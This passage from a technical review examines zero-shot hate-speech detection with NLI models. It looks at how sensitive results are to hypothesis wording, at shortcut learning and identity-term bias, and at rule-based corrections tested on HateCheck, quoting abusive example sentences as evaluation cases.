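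The hypothesis that scored best sometimes named the wrong target. When the researchers split FRENK by topic, Flan-T5 did best on the comments about migrants with "This text is misandric", meaning hostile to men. Its F1 was 75.1 with that hypothesis, compared with 61.6 for "This text is hostile to migrants" and 55.6 for "This text is xenophobic". XLM-RoBERTa's best hypothesis for the same comments was about hostility to the LGBTQ+ community, and its best for the comments about LGBT people was "This text is xenophobic". Only BART did best with a matching hypothesis on both topics, and on the LGBT comments "This text is hostile to woman" scored less than half a point lower.

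These results show that a high score for a hypothesis does not necessarily mean the hypothesis is true of the comment. A high score for "misandric" from Flan-T5 is evidence that a comment about migrants is abusive, but it does not measure hostility to men. Anyone who chose labels purely by F1 could end up with a fairly accurate detector whose labels mislead the people reading them.

### Possible explanations

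Part of this sensitivity to wording is common to NLI models and unrelated to toxicity. Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, took NLI pairs that a model had classified correctly and used another model to write five paraphrases of each hypothesis. They kept a paraphrase only if the NLI model itself predicted that it and the original entailed each other. Two annotators then checked 100 paraphrases and found 99% equivalent to the original.

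At least one of the five paraphrases changed BART's answer on 12.4% of the MNLI pairs and RoBERTa's on 11.6%. A distilled version of BART changed its answer on 16.8%. On SNLI, which BART and RoBERTa had not trained on, the figure was about 15% for both, and on the three parts of ANLI the figures ranged from 35% to 52%. Toxic comments are also unlike MNLI, so we should expect paraphrases to change the models' answers more often on them than on MNLI.

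This general weakness does not explain why particular words do well or badly. The design of HateCheck counts against one guess about why "contains" does well there, which is that the word suits comments that are only partly hateful or that quote something hateful. HateCheck's cases are short, so they have little room to mix hateful and harmless text. The test set also treats quoted hate speech as harmless if the writer condemns it. Such a text still literally contains hate speech, so if "contains" worked this way, it should lower accuracy on those cases.

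In *Analysis of Socially Unacceptable Discourse with Zero-shot Learning*, Ghilene, Niaouri and colleagues (2024) tested 19 verbs in the template "this text [verb] [label] speech", with labels such as "hate" or "offensive". Their results also count against any general advantage for "contains". The table gives F1 scores for five of the verbs, averaged over their datasets and multiplied by 100. mDeBERTa is a multilingual relative of DeBERTa.

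| Verb | RoBERTa-MNLI | BART-MNLI | XLM-RoBERTa | mDeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contains | 45.7 | 27.6 | 40.9 | 30.5 |
| expresses | 44.5 | 35.7 | 32.9 | 37.3 |
| discusses | 34.8 | 37.9 | 34.5 | 38.9 |
| has | 41.1 | 32.5 | 39.3 | 12.9 |
| supports | 22.6 | 44.4 | 31.9 | 30.3 |

"Contains" was the best of the 19 verbs for RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa but the worst for BART, although Goldzycher and Schneider had found it best for BART. "Supports" was the best for BART and the worst for RoBERTa. The two studies used different texts, and in the example that Ghilene and colleagues give, the scores for the labels add up to 1, so a higher score for one label means lower scores for the others. A verb that works well for a single hypothesis may do little to separate "hate speech" from "offensive speech".

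A second guess is that words like "misandric" are rare in NLI data, so the model reacts mainly to their negative tone, which could explain why a label about men picks out abuse of migrants. MNLI's sources make this plausible, but neither Yuzbashyan and colleagues nor Ghilene and colleagues counted how often their labels occur in NLI data. Rarity also can't be the whole explanation, because "racist" is a common word and was still Flan-T5's best label for comments about LGBT people.

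There is better evidence that a model applies a label differently from the dataset. With the hypothesis "That contains hate speech", BART correctly classified as non-hateful only 7.7% of the HateCheck cases that insult an individual without attacking a protected group, so in effect it applies "hate speech" to abuse in general. The correlations found by Yuzbashyan and colleagues also fit this explanation, since a model that applies a label in its own way would do so across datasets.

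Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, found something similar in an LLM. On HateCheck, Mistral had the same macro F1 (0.79) with no definition of hate speech as with one that actually described offensive language, and 0.75 with HateCheck's own definition. They inferred that Mistral's working definition of hate speech is close to offensive language. However, a different sense of "xenophobic" cannot explain the 13.8-point drop from replacing "This text" with "It", because the label is the same in both sentences.

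### Choosing the wording on the test set

If a paper tries many wordings and reports only the best score, that score is higher than a user without labels should expect, because finding the best wording requires the test set's labels. Large differences between wordings make this practice tempting.

The user does not know which wording is best. Someone who picked one of Goldzycher and Schneider's 28 wordings at random could expect about 75.1% on HateCheck, not the 79.4% that the best wording gets. This difference can affect a study's conclusions. Perspective API got 76.6%, so the best wording beats it by 2.8 points, while the average wording falls 1.5 points short. Still, 17 of the 28 wordings beat Perspective.

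The other reason is chance. Chance affects every measured score, and it has probably raised the highest of many scores. The effect is larger when the test set is small. For an accuracy of about 75%, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 0.7 points on HateCheck's 3,728 cases but 1.5 points on OLID's 860 tweets. Yuzbashyan and colleagues chose the best of 111 hypotheses separately for each model and dataset when they compared NLI models with supervised classifiers, so that comparison favours the NLI models. Ghilene and colleagues also chose each model's template by its scores before using it in their main evaluation.

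Testing the chosen hypothesis on different data removes the selection bias. On ETHOS, "That contains hate speech" scored 69.6%, almost ten points lower than on HateCheck. But ETHOS consists of real comments rather than short constructed sentences, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the choice of wording and how much from harder texts.

### Averaging over several wordings

A user without labels can avoid choosing by running several hypotheses and averaging their scores:

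score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores that one comment gets with *n* different wordings. If three wordings give 0.72, 0.41 and 0.55, the average is 0.56, just over a threshold of 0.5. A user who chose only the second wording would have labelled the comment harmless.

In *Natural Language Inference Prompts for Zero-shot Emotion Classification in Text across Corpora*, Plaza-del-Arco, Martín-Valdivia and Klinger (2022) tested averaging across wordings with three NLI models. The best single wording was the bare name of the emotion for tweets, "This text expresses …" for people's accounts of events, and "This person feels …" for blogs. This held for all three models, whereas in the study by Yuzbashyan and colleagues the best wording depended more on the model. The average was more stable across datasets than any single wording and did almost as well as the best one for each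 dataset.

These good results may not carry over to toxicity. Emotion classification compares the labels' scores with each other, so a wording that raises them all equally does no harm. With one toxicity hypothesis and a fixed threshold, the same shift would produce false positives. None of the three toxicity studies tried averaging. Averaging also can't correct an error that occurs with every wording, and each additional wording requires another forward pass.

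### Using a small labelled sample

A user who can label some comments can test the wordings on them. But Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, found that very small samples help little. They asked nine generative models for facts such as a person's birthplace, with an average of 12 prompts per kind of fact, and chose a prompt using only five labelled examples. The chosen prompts were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best ones and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best. For most model sizes, a chosen prompt had about a 56% chance of beating the average prompt.

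Toxicity detection is a different task, but with a larger sample of 100 labelled comments, an accuracy of about 75% would have a standard error of roughly 4 points. A sample of that size is usually enough to reject a wording that is 12 points worse than the others, but not to choose between two that are one point apart. If only 10% of the comments are toxic, the sample contains about ten toxic ones, which is very few for estimating recall.

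The user could also train the model on the labels. Burnham, Kahn and colleagues (2024) report in *Political DEBATE* that 10 to 25 randomly chosen documents were enough to teach their NLI models a complex new labelling task. Neither training on labels nor using them to choose a hypothesis is zero-shot. Perez and colleagues argue that methods tuned on labelled examples should be compared with supervised classifiers given the same number of examples. The same comparison seems fair when labels are used to choose hypotheses.

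### Adding a definition

Putting definitions in the hypothesis has mostly failed to improve NLI models' results, although it is the obvious remedy when a model applies the term "hate speech" too broadly. Yin and colleagues got worse results from dictionary definitions than from label names, and Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found that definitions were the worst of the wordings they compared. *EpiLens* (2026), which describes a system for classifying epidemiology papers, reports that replacing label names with one-sentence definitions also lowered a newer DeBERTa model's scores on most tasks. Burnham and colleagues advise keeping hypotheses short and reducing the task to a simple yes-or-no question.

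LLMs can take longer instructions, but for them too, how much definitions help depends on the model. The table shows Melis and colleagues' macro F1 scores on HateCheck, multiplied by 100.

| Model | No definition | HateCheck's definition | Best definition tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 84.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.6 | 75.1 | 81.7 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 72.2 | 76.0 | 76.3 |

Every definition improved Flan-T5's results, while Llama-3 did best without one. Melis and colleagues suspect that Llama-3 had already seen HateCheck in training. The last column has the same selection problem, because they needed the labels to find the best definition. Mistral's best definition listed protected characteristics, described the possible consequences of hate speech and mentioned implicit hate, which is a lot of detail to fit into a single NLI hypothesis.

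### Searching for wordings and training on them

Yuzbashyan and colleagues left automatic search for a better hypothesis to future work. Generating candidates is now easy. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of errors in automated annotation, used OpenAI's o3 model to paraphrase its instructions, giving each task at least five versions, and checked the results by hand. Choosing a candidate is harder, because a program that compares thousands of wordings on labelled texts is much more likely than a researcher comparing 28 to find one that scores well by chance. The program therefore needs separate data for the final test.

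Another approach is to make the model less sensitive to wording. Burnham and colleagues fine-tuned NLI models on about 200,000 political documents, 41,871 of them from hate speech and toxicity datasets. They had GPT-4o write three synonymous versions of each of their 852 hypotheses, removed the poor ones and swapped some common words, such as "text" and "document". They assigned the resulting 2,834 wordings to documents at random so that the model would learn to treat synonymous hypotheses alike.

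The researchers' models detected hate speech much better than the general NLI models and LLMs they tested, on hypotheses that had not appeared in training. The researchers think this is mainly because their models had learned the definitions in their datasets, so the comparison does not show how much the varied wording helped. A model trained on labelled hate speech is also no longer zero-shot in the strict sense.

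### Wording effects in large language models

Switching to an LLM does not by itself solve the problem, because the user still has to write an instruction. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that rearranging the clauses of an instruction shifted the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, although replacing words with synonyms made little difference. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), Mistral labelled 37.1% of texts as opposed to abortion with one reasonable prompt and 53.9% with another, when the true share was 67.5%. Mistral is far from the strongest model of 2026, and stronger ones may vary less.

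Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Next Token*, reduced the variation without using labelled data. LLM classifiers usually score each label by its probability of being the next word, which depends heavily on how the prompt ends. Qian and colleagues added placeholders after the prompt to also use the model's predictions for later positions. With a 13-billion-parameter model, this cut the standard deviation of accuracy across more than 30 prompts from about 10 points to 1, averaged over seven datasets. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it fell only from 9 points to 6, and it rose on two datasets. The method needs a model that predicts words, so it does not work with an NLI model's three logits.

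Researchers can at least report how much their results vary with the wording. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) recommends treating a set of prompts as the measuring instrument and reporting the distribution of results, and *Two Wrongs, No Right* recommends comparing at least two combinations of model and prompt. For an NLI model, this would mean publishing the score of every hypothesis tried, as Goldzycher and Schneider did.

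## Whether the model draws an inference or matches words

The method assumes that a toxic text entails the sentence "This text is toxic" and that a harmless text does not. If so, a model that is good at inference should also be good at detecting toxicity. But a model could label many comments correctly by associating words like "idiot" with words like "toxic", without working out what the comment says about anyone. Inference and word association would give the same label for most comments, but different labels for quotations, negations and veiled insults.

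### What a toxic text entails

Williams and colleagues define an entailed hypothesis in MNLI as one that is "necessarily true or appropriate whenever the premise is true". Entailment is therefore judged as if the premise were true, which suits some kinds of toxic text much better than others.

If the comment "You are a complete idiot" is true, the person addressed is an idiot. It does not follow that the comment is an insult, because it would be one even if it were false. That conclusion follows only if we read the premise as "Someone wrote: 'You are a complete idiot.'" Anyone who knows what "idiot" means would then conclude that the comment is insulting. The words "or appropriate" may allow this reading, though MNLI's hypotheses are normally about situations, not remarks.

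"My boss called me a complete idiot" is a much better fit, since it describes an event, as many MNLI premises do. It clearly entails "The boss insulted the writer." But the comment is a complaint and isn't toxic. Even "This text contains an insult" is literally true of it, because it repeats one. Entailment therefore works more naturally for reported insults than for direct ones, although a moderator needs to catch the direct ones.

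The hardest case is a hostile comment with no hostile words, such as "Funny how things only started going missing after your family moved in." Most readers would take this as an accusation of theft, but the writer could deny it. An annotator applying MNLI's standard of "definitely correct" could reasonably choose neutral. *Logic Against Bias* (Luo and Glass, 2023) cites an older, looser definition that only requires the hypothesis to be likely. The comment would probably meet that definition.

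Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025), in *Entailed Between the Lines*, measured how well NLI data covers such cases. They call an entailment "implied" if the reader needs an extra step to reach it, such as applying world knowledge or the conventions of conversation. They estimate that only 3.68% of MNLI's entailments are implied. A large network they fine-tuned on MNLI recognised 96.5% of the explicit entailments in their own test set but only 52.8% of the implied ones. Fine-tuning on ANLI, where 15.66% of entailments are implied, raised recognition of implied entailments to 71.4%. Their test uses everyday implications, such as answering an invitation with "I am too tired", so the figures may not apply to veiled abuse.

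Goldzycher and Schneider found that BART-MNLI caught 89.3% of HateCheck's implicitly hateful cases, which is some evidence that the model draws inferences. But it also flagged every case of counterspeech, so some of that success may come from flagging too much.

### BERT without NLI training

Ma, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Entailment-based Zero-shot Text Classification*, asked how much NLI training contributes to the method. BERT's pretraining included next-sentence prediction, in which the network receives two pieces of text as one sequence and predicts whether the second followed the first in the original document. They gave BERT, without fine-tuning, the same texts and label sentences as the NLI models and used its "next sentence" score in place of an entailment score.

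They compared it with BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI, RTE (a small, older NLI dataset) and FEVER (claims to check against Wikipedia). None of their six test sets concerns toxicity. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for emotions and emergency needs, where it gives F1 weighted by class size and multiplied by 100.

| Test set | Always the commonest label | RTE | FEVER | MNLI (best run) | No NLI training |
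|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo topics | 10.0 | 43.8 | 40.1 | 49.1 | 53.1 |
| Emotions | 5.9 | 12.6 | 24.7 | 19.9 | 16.1 |
| Emergency needs | 11.0 | 37.2 | 21.0 | 14.5 | 19.9 |
| AG's News topics | 25.0 | 56.7 | 78.3 | 77.7 | 78.3 |
| Film reviews | 50.9 | 52.5 | 71.7 | 67.5 | 79.7 |
| Voice commands | 17.7 | 56.4 | 69.4 | 77.6 | 81.3 |

With the label sentence placed before the text, BERT without NLI training equalled or beat all three NLI models on four of the six test sets. Putting the text first, as in NLI, lowered its scores on AG's News, film reviews and voice commands, and it then beat the MNLI model on only three test sets. The NLI models' scores also varied widely across test sets. The model trained on RTE was easily the best at classifying emergency needs but hardly better than guessing on film reviews.

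Training the same model again could change the results almost as much. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI five times with different random seeds and settings. All five runs scored between 90.0% and 90.8% on MNLI's development set, but their accuracy ranged from 26.9% to 50.2% on Yahoo topics and from 50.0% to 77.7% on AG's News. A user therefore can't tell from the MNLI score alone how well a model will classify topics. When the researchers used labelled texts on some of the topics to decide when to stop training, accuracy on the remaining topics varied much less (44.2% to 51.7% for Yahoo), but this requires the labels that zero-shot classification is meant to avoid.

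The researchers suspected that the models were relying on individual words, so they shuffled the words of each text to test this. The MNLI model became slightly more accurate on both topic datasets but lost 6.4 points on film reviews. This is weaker evidence of word matching than it seems, because a person could also recognise a sports article from its shuffled words. A shuffling test on toxic comments would be more informative, because toxicity often depends on who is saying what about whom, and shuffling destroys that information.

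In one error, the model trained on FEVER gave the request "rate current essay a zero" a score of only 0.140 for "I want to rate a book". The score rose to 0.758 when "five" replaced "zero". The model had probably learned to treat "zero" as a sign of non-entailment, because in FEVER the word occurs in 407 pairs where the evidence refutes the claim and in 122 where it supports it.

Other errors occurred because the model applied entailment too strictly. For a request to reserve somewhere nearby for a party of four, the MNLI model scored "I want to book a restaurant" at 0.012 and "I want to book a place" at 0.918. The request is probably for a restaurant but doesn't have to be, so the low score is correct by MNLI's standard even though the test set counts it as an error. For the same reason, the model could classify the comment about things going missing as non-toxic.

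### The word-overlap shortcut

The best-known evidence that NLI models use shortcuts comes from HANS, a test set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built for *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). They suspected that models choose entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Such a model would correctly label "The actor paid the judge" as entailed by "The judge was paid by the actor", but would wrongly label it as entailed by "The actor was paid by the judge" too.

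Training on MNLI does little to discourage word matching. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training pairs for which it gives the right label and only 261 for which it gives the wrong one. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, so a model could still label them correctly with a second shortcut, treating negation as a sign of contradiction.

HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates, half of them entailments. BERT fine-tuned on MNLI got nearly all the entailments right and did far worse than chance on the rest. It got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". On a sample of HANS, crowdworkers averaged 76% and linguists 97%. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar pairs to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS, so its earlier errors came largely from the data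 and not the network.

Strict word matching can't explain much in toxicity detection, because "This text is toxic" shares hardly any words with most comments. It could matter for counterspeech that uses the words "hate speech". A related weakness, treating supposed statements as asserted ones, seems more relevant. For example, a model may conclude from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept. Such a model may well treat quoted insults as asserted too.

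Ma and colleagues tested whether removing shortcuts would help classification and saw no real improvement. They tried three methods: adding grammatically altered pairs to the training data, giving less weight to pairs that a simple word-overlap model gets right, and training the network alongside such a model so that it would learn something else. All three raised overall accuracy on HANS, from 53.0% to between 64.5% and 67.3%. On the six classification datasets, 8 of the 18 resulting scores went up and 10 went down.

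That conclusion may be too pessimistic, because the ordinary model in this comparison was the best of several runs. On both topic datasets, all three altered models beat the average of the five ordinary runs, which was 39.0% for Yahoo and 63.7% for AG's News. Runs differed by more than 20 points, so a comparison with just one of them can't show whether removing the shortcut helps.

In *LIME*, Park and Lee (2022) responded to Ma and colleagues with a different remedy. They had BART-MNLI label a collection of texts, discarded labels with confidence below 50%, and trained a new BERT classifier on the rest. Macro F1 rose from 67.5 to 79.6 on one news dataset, from 80.0 to 87.2 on AG's News and from 79.3 to 92.2 on Wikipedia topics, but only from 94.8 to 95.2 on restaurant reviews. The new classifier seems to correct scattered errors. It would be much less likely to correct a consistent one, such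 as treating all counterspeech as hateful, because its training labels would contain the same mistake.

### Evidence from BTZSC

The results of the BTZSC benchmark of March 2026 are much more favourable to NLI training. Aarab tested three networks without it, and their macro F1 averaged between 0.27 and 0.30 over the 22 datasets, while the 11 NLI models averaged between 0.49 and 0.60. After NLI training, BERT-large improved from 0.30 to 0.53 and the large version of DeBERTa from 0.27 to 0.59.

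This does not fully answer Ma and colleagues, because Aarab used the untrained networks differently. Each network worked like an embedding model, with one vector for the text (*u*) and one for the label sentence (*v*), and the label with the highest cosine similarity won:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Ma and colleagues used BERT's next-sentence score, which comes from a part of the model trained to judge two texts together. Nothing in BERT's pretraining makes this score a good measure of whether a label fits a text.

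This matters a lot on AG's News and Yahoo topics, two datasets that both studies used. Without NLI training, Aarab's BERT-large had macro F1 scores of 0.17 and 0.08 on them. The smaller BERT that Ma and colleagues tested classified at least 72% and 50% of the texts correctly, whichever order they used. The classes are equal in size, so the difference between macro F1 and accuracy can't account for such a gap. Even after NLI training, BERT-large reached only 0.74 and 0.21. So NLI training is clearly better than no training in comparing texts, but BTZSC does not show that it is better than next-sentence training.

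The result for toxicity is weaker than the average. On Wikipedia comments, the untrained networks scored 0.53 to 0.60, about the same as BART-MNLI's 0.55, although the other NLI models scored higher.

Aarab also checked whether models that are better at NLI are better zero-shot classifiers. Aarab measured NLI skill by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen entailed pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-entailed pair. Among NLI models, classification scores rose almost linearly with AUROC, and LLMs showed a similar pattern. Embedding models showed no clear relationship, and the best of them classified as well as the best NLI models, which suggests that much text classification requires no inference.

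We would expect this straight line if NLI models classify by inference, but it could have other causes. A larger or better pretrained network tends to do better at both tasks. Nine of the 11 NLI models also trained on the five NLI collections that supplied the AUROC test, while BART-MNLI and a small RoBERTa model had less varied training. The pattern is also consistent with the unstable runs that Ma and colleagues found. NLI skill may help predict which of two quite different models classifies better, but not which of two runs does when they are less than a point apart on MNLI.

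### Profanity, negation and group names

If an NLI model only matched words, it should flag harmless profanity ("This damn printer is broken again"), negated hate ("Nobody should hate immigrants") and harmless mentions of groups that are often abused. On HateCheck, BART-MNLI did flag most of the first two, clearing only 43.0% of the harmless profanity and a third of the negated hate. But it cleared 96.0% of neutral statements about protected groups and 97.4% of positive ones.

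The results for negation also count against the idea that the model uses the shortcut "negation means contradiction". A model that used it would correctly reject the hypothesis "That contains hate speech" for negated hate, but would miss hateful statements made by negating something positive. BART-MNLI caught all of those statements. The model seems to respond to hostile content in the comment without reliably determining whether the writer endorses it. It therefore seems to do more than match single words, but it falls short of the inference that the method assumes.

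The good results on group names may be an advantage over supervised classifiers. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) describes a known bias of many hate speech detectors, which wrongly flag text that merely mentions identity terms. One likely reason is that group names are common in the abusive comments those detectors learn from. An NLI model isn't trained on toxicity labels, so it can't learn that association from them, though it may have learned others in pretraining.

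### Tests of identity-term bias

Dev, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings*, tested NLI models directly for such associations. The correct label for the premise "The rude person visited the bishop" and the hypothesis "The Uzbekistani person visited the bishop" is neutral, but one model gave entailment a probability of 0.842. They combined 26 words such as "evil" and "smart" with 32 nationalities and many everyday actions to make 2.1 million such pairs, all of which should be neutral. Their two models chose a different label for 24% and 22% of them. For pairs about religions, the figures were 24% and 35%.

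Those models used GloVe and ELMo, older ways of representing words, and learned NLI from image captions. The researchers tested BERT only for gender, where it labelled 40% of the pairs neutral. Word overlap may also have inflated the errors, because the premise and hypothesis differ by a single word. But removing the part of the GloVe vectors associated with nationality raised the neutral share from 76% to 89%, so the group names probably caused some of the errors.

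Luo and Glass got more encouraging results with BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI. They used StereoSet, which gives a context and three continuations, one stereotyped, one contrary to the stereotype and one unrelated. The score rewards choosing related continuations without favouring the stereotype:

score = L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

Here L is the percentage of tests in which the model chooses a related continuation, and S is the percentage in which it chooses the stereotype over its opposite. A model with L = 90 and S = 60 scores 72, and a perfect model scores 100. With whole-sentence continuations, RoBERTa scored 88.5 when Luo and Glass ranked the continuations by entailment score, and 93.7 when they used the model's three labels. The best RoBERTa model trained on sentence similarity scored 76.4.

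The labels did better because a model can classify both the stereotype and its opposite as neutral, even when their entailment scores differ slightly. The drop-neutral rule removes that option, so it could label a harmless comment toxic if a group name makes entailment slightly more likely than contradiction.

Neither study used a hypothesis about toxicity. A more direct test would change only the group named in a comment and keep the hypothesis the same. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) makes a similar comparison for LLMs, using HateCheck's templates. The LLM Hy4 missed hateful statements about women up to 8.3 percentage points more often than otherwise identical statements about other groups. The difference was 4.4 points for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM. One sentence Hy4 missed was "I really can't stand women like you." For the other groups, the differences were too small to distinguish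 from chance.

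## Which texts are misclassified, and corrections that use several hypotheses

With the hypothesis "That contains hate speech", BART-MNLI labels 79.4% of HateCheck cases correctly, and most of its mistakes are false positives. Goldzycher and Schneider give its accuracy on each of the 29 types of text, and Röttger and colleagues give the number of cases of each type. Multiplying the two shows that the model flagged 2,465 of the 2,563 hateful cases (96.2% recall) and 670 of the 1,165 harmless ones (a 57.5% false positive rate).

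### Errors on harmless text

The table lists HateCheck's 11 harmless types, starting with the ones the model got wrong most often.

| Type | Example | Cases | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterspeech that quotes hate speech | "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 173 | 0.0 |
| Counterspeech that refers to it directly | "You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting." | 141 | 0.0 |
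| Abuse of individuals | "You make me sick." | 65 | 7.7 |
| Abuse of unprotected groups | "Artists are parasites to our society." | 62 | 11.3 |
| Negated hateful statements | "No immigrant deserves to die." | 133 | 33.1 |
| Reclaimed slurs | A slur that members of a group use for themselves | 81 | 33.3 |
| Harmless profanity | "F*cking hell, what a day" | 100 | 43.0 |
| Abuse of objects | "I really can't stand cauliflower." | 65 | 63.1 |
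| Innocent words that look like slurs | "I had this queer feeling we were being watched." | 30 | 76.7 |
| Neutral statements about groups | "I live with two immigrants." | 126 | 96.0 |
| Positive statements about groups | "I love immigrants." | 189 | 97.4 |

Counterspeech and negated hate account for 403 of the 670 false positives. Flagging these texts is a serious fault in almost any use, because it penalises people for arguing against hate speech.

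Another 196 false positives come from the four types that have no protected target: harmless profanity, and abuse of individuals, unprotected groups or objects. Many of these texts are offensive, so flagging them is an error only if the goal is to detect hate speech. But the model also flagged 37% of the complaints about objects, such as cauliflower, and these aren't toxic by any common definition.

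Other detectors have trouble with many of the same texts. When Röttger and colleagues tested Perspective API in December 2020, it classified only 16% of the counterspeech with quotations, 18% of the other counterspeech and 4% of the negated hate as non-hateful. By comparison, BART-MNLI was worse on counterspeech but better on negation. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, found that they still flagged too much counterspeech and too many reclaimed slurs.

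### High recall and misspelled hate speech

BART-MNLI detected every case in six of the 18 hateful types, including explicit hatred, dehumanising statements and direct threats. Its lowest score among these types was 85.4%, for hate expressed with a slur.

It also did well on the five types of misspelled hate speech, which seems surprising for a model fine-tuned on government reports, fiction and telephone conversations. It caught 97.7% of the cases with swapped letters ("I haet immigrants"), 97.7% of those with extra spaces inside words, 93.1% of those with digits in place of letters, 88.6% of those with missing letters and 87.9% of those with missing spaces between words.

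However, all the misspelled cases in HateCheck are hateful, so a model that flagged every misspelled sentence would get a perfect score on them. BART-MNLI flagged 708 (93%) of these 760 cases, but it also flagged 660 (78%) of the 850 harmless cases that aren't neutral or positive statements about groups. Some of its success on misspellings therefore probably comes from a tendency to label any alarming text hateful.

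That can't be the whole explanation, because the model flagged almost no sentences like "I love immigrants". Something about "haet" must have made a difference. The model may have recognised it as "hate" or reacted to the odd spelling. Harmless misspelled sentences such as "I lvoe immigrants" would help settle this, but HateCheck has none.

### Four rules for correcting the label

Goldzycher and Schneider used this error analysis to write four rules. Each rule keeps "That contains hate speech" as the main hypothesis and adds supporting hypotheses about other aspects of the text. The same model scores all the hypotheses, using the drop-neutral rule and a threshold of 0.5, and each rule then combines the answers using simple logic.

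| Rule | Supporting hypotheses | Effect on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Target | "This text is about women", and the same for trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants | Changes "hateful" to "not hateful" if the model rejects all seven |
| Quotation | "This text supports [X]", where [X] replaces the quotation | Labels a text with a quotation hateful only if the quotation is hateful and the rest supports it |
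| Self-reference | "This text is about myself" | Changes "hateful" to "not hateful" if the model accepts it |
| Comparison | "This text has a negative sentiment"; "This text is about insects", and the same for apes, primates, rats and a plague; the seven target hypotheses | Changes "not hateful" to "hateful" if the model accepts a target, the negative sentiment and at least one of the comparisons |

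The target rule applies the definition of hate speech. The self-reference rule relies on the observation that people often apply reclaimed slurs to themselves. Goldzycher and Schneider admit that this is crude, since people also use reclaimed slurs for friends. Only the comparison rule can add a hateful label. It checks for dehumanising comparisons, which often contain no hostile words.

The rules make the method considerably slower. A text without a quotation can need 15 forward passes: one for the main hypothesis, seven for the targets, one for self-reference, one for sentiment and five for the comparisons. At the speed that Zaratiana and colleagues measured on an ordinary processor, this would take about five seconds per text. Checking the target and self-reference only for texts that the main hypothesis flags could save some of that time, because these two rules can't change the labels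 of other texts.

### The quotation rule step by step

Take the comment "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful." With the main hypothesis alone, the model labels it hateful, as it does every other case of this type. The quotation rule handles it as follows:

1. A search for quotation marks finds the words "immigrants are scum". The program makes this the first premise.
2. The program puts a placeholder where the quotation was, which gives a second premise: "Statements like [X] are deeply hurtful."
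3. The model compares the first premise with "That contains hate speech" and accepts the hypothesis.
4. The model compares the second premise with "This text supports [X]" and rejects the hypothesis.
5. The quotation is hateful but the writer does not support it, so the final label is "not hateful".

This splits one difficult question into two easier ones, so the model no longer has to infer the writer's attitude from a sentence that also contains an attack on immigrants.

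The rule doesn't check whether the writer's own words are hateful. It would label the comment "The mayor says 'everyone is welcome', but immigrants are scum" as "not hateful", because the quotation is harmless. Anyone who knew about the rule could hide an attack by adding a harmless quotation.

### Gains and losses on HateCheck

Using all four rules raises accuracy on HateCheck from 79.4% to 87.3%. The next table shows how many errors each rule fixed and how many it introduced, calculated from the published percentages and case counts.

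| Rule | Corrected | Newly wrong | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 206 | 82 | +3.3 |
| Quotation | 173 | 0 | +4.6 |
| Self-reference | 59 | 33 | +0.7 |
| Comparison | 8 | 0 | +0.2 |

Together, the rules cut the false positive rate from 57.5% to about 24%, while recall falls from 96.2% to about 92%. Macro F1 rises from 0.71 to 0.85. The figures for the individual types imply an overall accuracy of 87.1%, slightly less than the published total. For most purposes, the drop in false positives is worth the lost recall, but a user who cares mainly about recall could drop the three rules that remove hateful labels.

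The target rule corrects most of the errors it was meant to correct. Accuracy rises from 7.7% to 78.5% on abuse of individuals, from 11.3% to 95.2% on abuse of unprotected groups, from 43.0% to 92.0% on harmless profanity, and to 100% on abuse of objects.

However, the rule also clears hateful texts in which the model fails to detect the targeted group. Accuracy on hate expressed with slurs falls by 14.6 points, to 70.8%, apparently because the model did not always link a slur to the group it refers to. Accuracy also falls by 12.7 points where digits replace letters and by 11.0 points where extra spaces break up words. In these cases the model had labelled the text hate speech without detecting its target, which is further evidence that its success on misspellings was partly luck.

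Some of the rule's gains are also accidental. It corrected 33 cases of counterspeech and negated hate only because the model failed to detect the protected group mentioned in them. The rule should not have changed these predictions. When Goldzycher and Schneider tested the target hypotheses separately, each detected between 90% and 94% of the cases about its group, so such misses are not rare.

Another weakness is that the supporting hypotheses test whether a text is about a group, but not whether the abuse is aimed at that group. The rule would leave a hateful label on "My boss is an idiot for firing two immigrants" because the sentence is about immigrants and abuses somebody.

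The quotation rule raises accuracy on counterspeech with quotations from 0% to 100% and changes no other results. This overstates how well the rule works, because the writers in these cases condemn everything they quote. A program that cleared every text with quotation marks would probably have done just as well. A proper test would also need texts that quote hate speech with approval.

Goldzycher and Schneider tried to catch hateful words outside the quotation by applying the main hypothesis to the rest of the text too, but accuracy on this type of counterspeech fell back to 0%. They suggest that the model mistakes the strong negative emotion in counterspeech for hate. For example, "Statements like [X] are deeply hurtful" is angry even without the quotation.

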